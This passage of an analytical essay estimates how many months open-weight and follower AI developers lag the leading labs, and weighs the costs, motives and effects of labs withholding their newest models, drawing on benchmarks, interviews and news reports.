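The estimates vary partly by subject, since a developer can be close behind in programming and far behind in something else. The larger difference, between public and private questions, probably reflects how developers train their models. They can train on tasks like those in a public benchmark, or let its questions slip into the training data, which makes the model look better than it is. Private tests may instead understate a model's ability, because testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured copy may do worse than the original. The true lag on unfamiliar work may therefore be somewhat under eight to ten months, but it seems very unlikely to be as short as four.

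These figures all compare models that were already public, so the wait from first internal use is longer by the time the closed model spent inside its developer. Adding the 105 days before Fable 5 went on sale turns a lag of four months into about 7.5 months, and a lag of eight to ten months into 11.5 to 13.5 months. This probably overstates the wait for an ordinary model, because Anthropic had an unusual reason to hold Mythos Preview back.

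### Why the lag in research ability may be different

None of these estimates measures research ability separately. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) warned that an average can hide one test on which a model does dramatically worse, and he expected open models to stay six to nine months behind. K3's scores were uneven. It beat Fable 5 at searching the web and matched it on command-line tasks, but scored five points lower on PostTrainBench. K3's skill at web searches does not help a follower that wants to use it for training models.

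Another weakness of measuring lags by waiting for an open model to catch up is that it counts only the gaps that open models have already closed. If closed models have reached a level of research judgement that no open model has yet matched, the calculation omits that gap, however long it has lasted. This tends to make the lag look too short in the kinds of work where the leader is furthest ahead.

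The lag may also be shorter. Coding makes up much of AI research, and Lambert thinks open models will stay closest to closed ones in coding because public code is plentiful and a computer can check the results. Closed models also lose points when their safeguards are triggered. In Moonshot's tests on one long programming benchmark, Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model on 35% of the tasks, and K3 outscored it 42 to 35. The benchmark's makers consider this a flaw in the comparison, but the comparison is fair for a follower, who gets Fable 5 with its safeguards on.

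A lag of five to eight months after public release seems a reasonable guess for a follower planning its research, nearer five for coding and nearer eight for judgement. The guess is based on tests of things other than research, so a direct comparison on research tasks with private questions could easily change it.

### Withholding as the leader's answer

A leader could lengthen the delay on purpose. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading labs, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves.

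Participants were more evenly split on whether companies would release models that meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, found some of them through earlier participants, and used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The answers show how well-placed people reasoned, but they can't be treated as a poll of the field.

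Their reasons are more useful than the count. Twelve mentioned that a released model would speed up competitors, which is the symmetry objection from the leader's side. Ten pointed out that chips serving customers can't do research at the same time. One of them thought that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Six expected companies to worry about others copying or misusing the model. Another suggested a compromise in which a company never sells its largest model, only cheaper ones distilled from it.

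Events since then have partly borne them out. Anthropic did release a Mythos-class model, but in August it disclosed another model, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release. Staff were using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described it as one of the exploratory versions it often trains. It was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

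The gap seems to have grown by the autumn. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

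Anthropic went further on November 30, when Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. This wait shortens its researchers' head start over commercial customers. If Anthropic had waited 14 days with Mythos Preview, the head start would have been 91 days instead of 105. The pause on release lengthens the head start for as long as it lasts, so if it delays a finished model by more than 14 days, rivals will wait longer than they would have under the old practice.

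Withholding a model from rivals has the same competitive effect even if the motive is safety. The think tank IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between a company's internal models and public ones, and so increase the company's power over everyone else. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* also describes that power as uncomfortable, but points out that forcing a company to sell to its competitors has drawbacks too.

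### What withholding costs, and how a rival undoes it

The main argument against withholding models is financial, since customers pay for models they can use. Ten of the people Field and colleagues interviewed expected financial pressure to push companies towards release. One of them, a start-up founder, said that labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to do so. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown by more than $65 billion since it made Claude Code generally available in May 2025.

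A company that holds back its newest model can go on selling the previous one, so it is unknown how much revenue it would lose. If a tenth of $65 billion in annual revenue depended on having the newest model on sale, a delay of 3.5 months would cost about $1.9 billion, enough to rent some 72,000 H100 chips for a year at $3 an hour. But the leader's researchers could use the chips that would have served the new model's customers. The value of their work should be compared with what those customers would have paid for the same chips, which might be a great deal if nobody else can match the model. The estimate of $1 million of work from $100,000 of computing power therefore doesn't by itself show that research is the better use of the chips.

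How much a company loses by withholding a model also depends on what its competitors do. OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a model every 51 days on average since Opus 4.5, so a wait of 105 days leaves room for two more releases. If a rival sells an equally capable model in that time, the company that withheld its own loses customers, and followers get the capability anyway. A follower needs only one willing seller, so its wait depends on the shortest delay among the leading labs.

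In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of the model's hacking ability, while Anthropic concluded that it did not need to pause its own most capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly and limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and had to convince investors that they were growing fast, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A company in that position loses much less by holding back one dangerous skill than by holding back a whole model.

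If all the leading labs withhold their newest models, followers must wait until one of them catches up. Judging by Kimi K3, this might not take long. When Moonshot announced K3, Fable 5 had been on sale for about 19 days in total, too short a time for it to have contributed much to K3. Moonshot came close to a Mythos-class model largely without access to one, though it may have learned much from older Claude models. A leader that withheld several generations in a row would cut off that source too, and followers might then take longer to catch up.

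Withholding a particular skill also protects the public less as open-weight models get better at it. Epoch AI found that by October, GLM-5.3 could write working attacks from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, for about $1,000 each. This is easier than finding unknown flaws, which Mythos Preview did, because a published fix shows an attacker where to look.

### When a follower stops publishing its weights

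Moonshot could also have kept K3's weights private. Its own researchers could still have used the model, but other followers would have lost the best one they could download. By Moonshot's figures, the next best was GLM-5.2, which scored two points lower on PostTrainBench and eight points lower on MLS-Bench-Lite. Followers might have rented access to K3 instead, but Moonshot could have refused them, and in July it didn't have the capacity to serve new subscribers anyway.

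Moonshot publishes its models' weights partly because it is short of chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that open weights let a company use computing power that others have built, because other hosts serve the model to customers it can't reach. A follower with enough chips of its own would have less reason to publish, and K3's licence already requires larger hosts to reach an agreement first. But one strong developer is enough to maintain the supply of open models. OpenAI, Google and the American start-up Thinking Machines also publish weights, though OpenAI and Google don't release those of their best models.

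If Moonshot and Zhipu both stopped publishing their weights, estimates of the open-weight lag would become misleading. The measured lag would grow every month, even though the two companies' private models might be as close to the leader as before. Smaller followers would fall further behind because Moonshot and Zhipu would be withholding new models from them, as the leading American labs can already do to Moonshot and Zhipu. K3's weights would remain available, but a model from July 2026 becomes less useful as a research tool each time the frontier advances.
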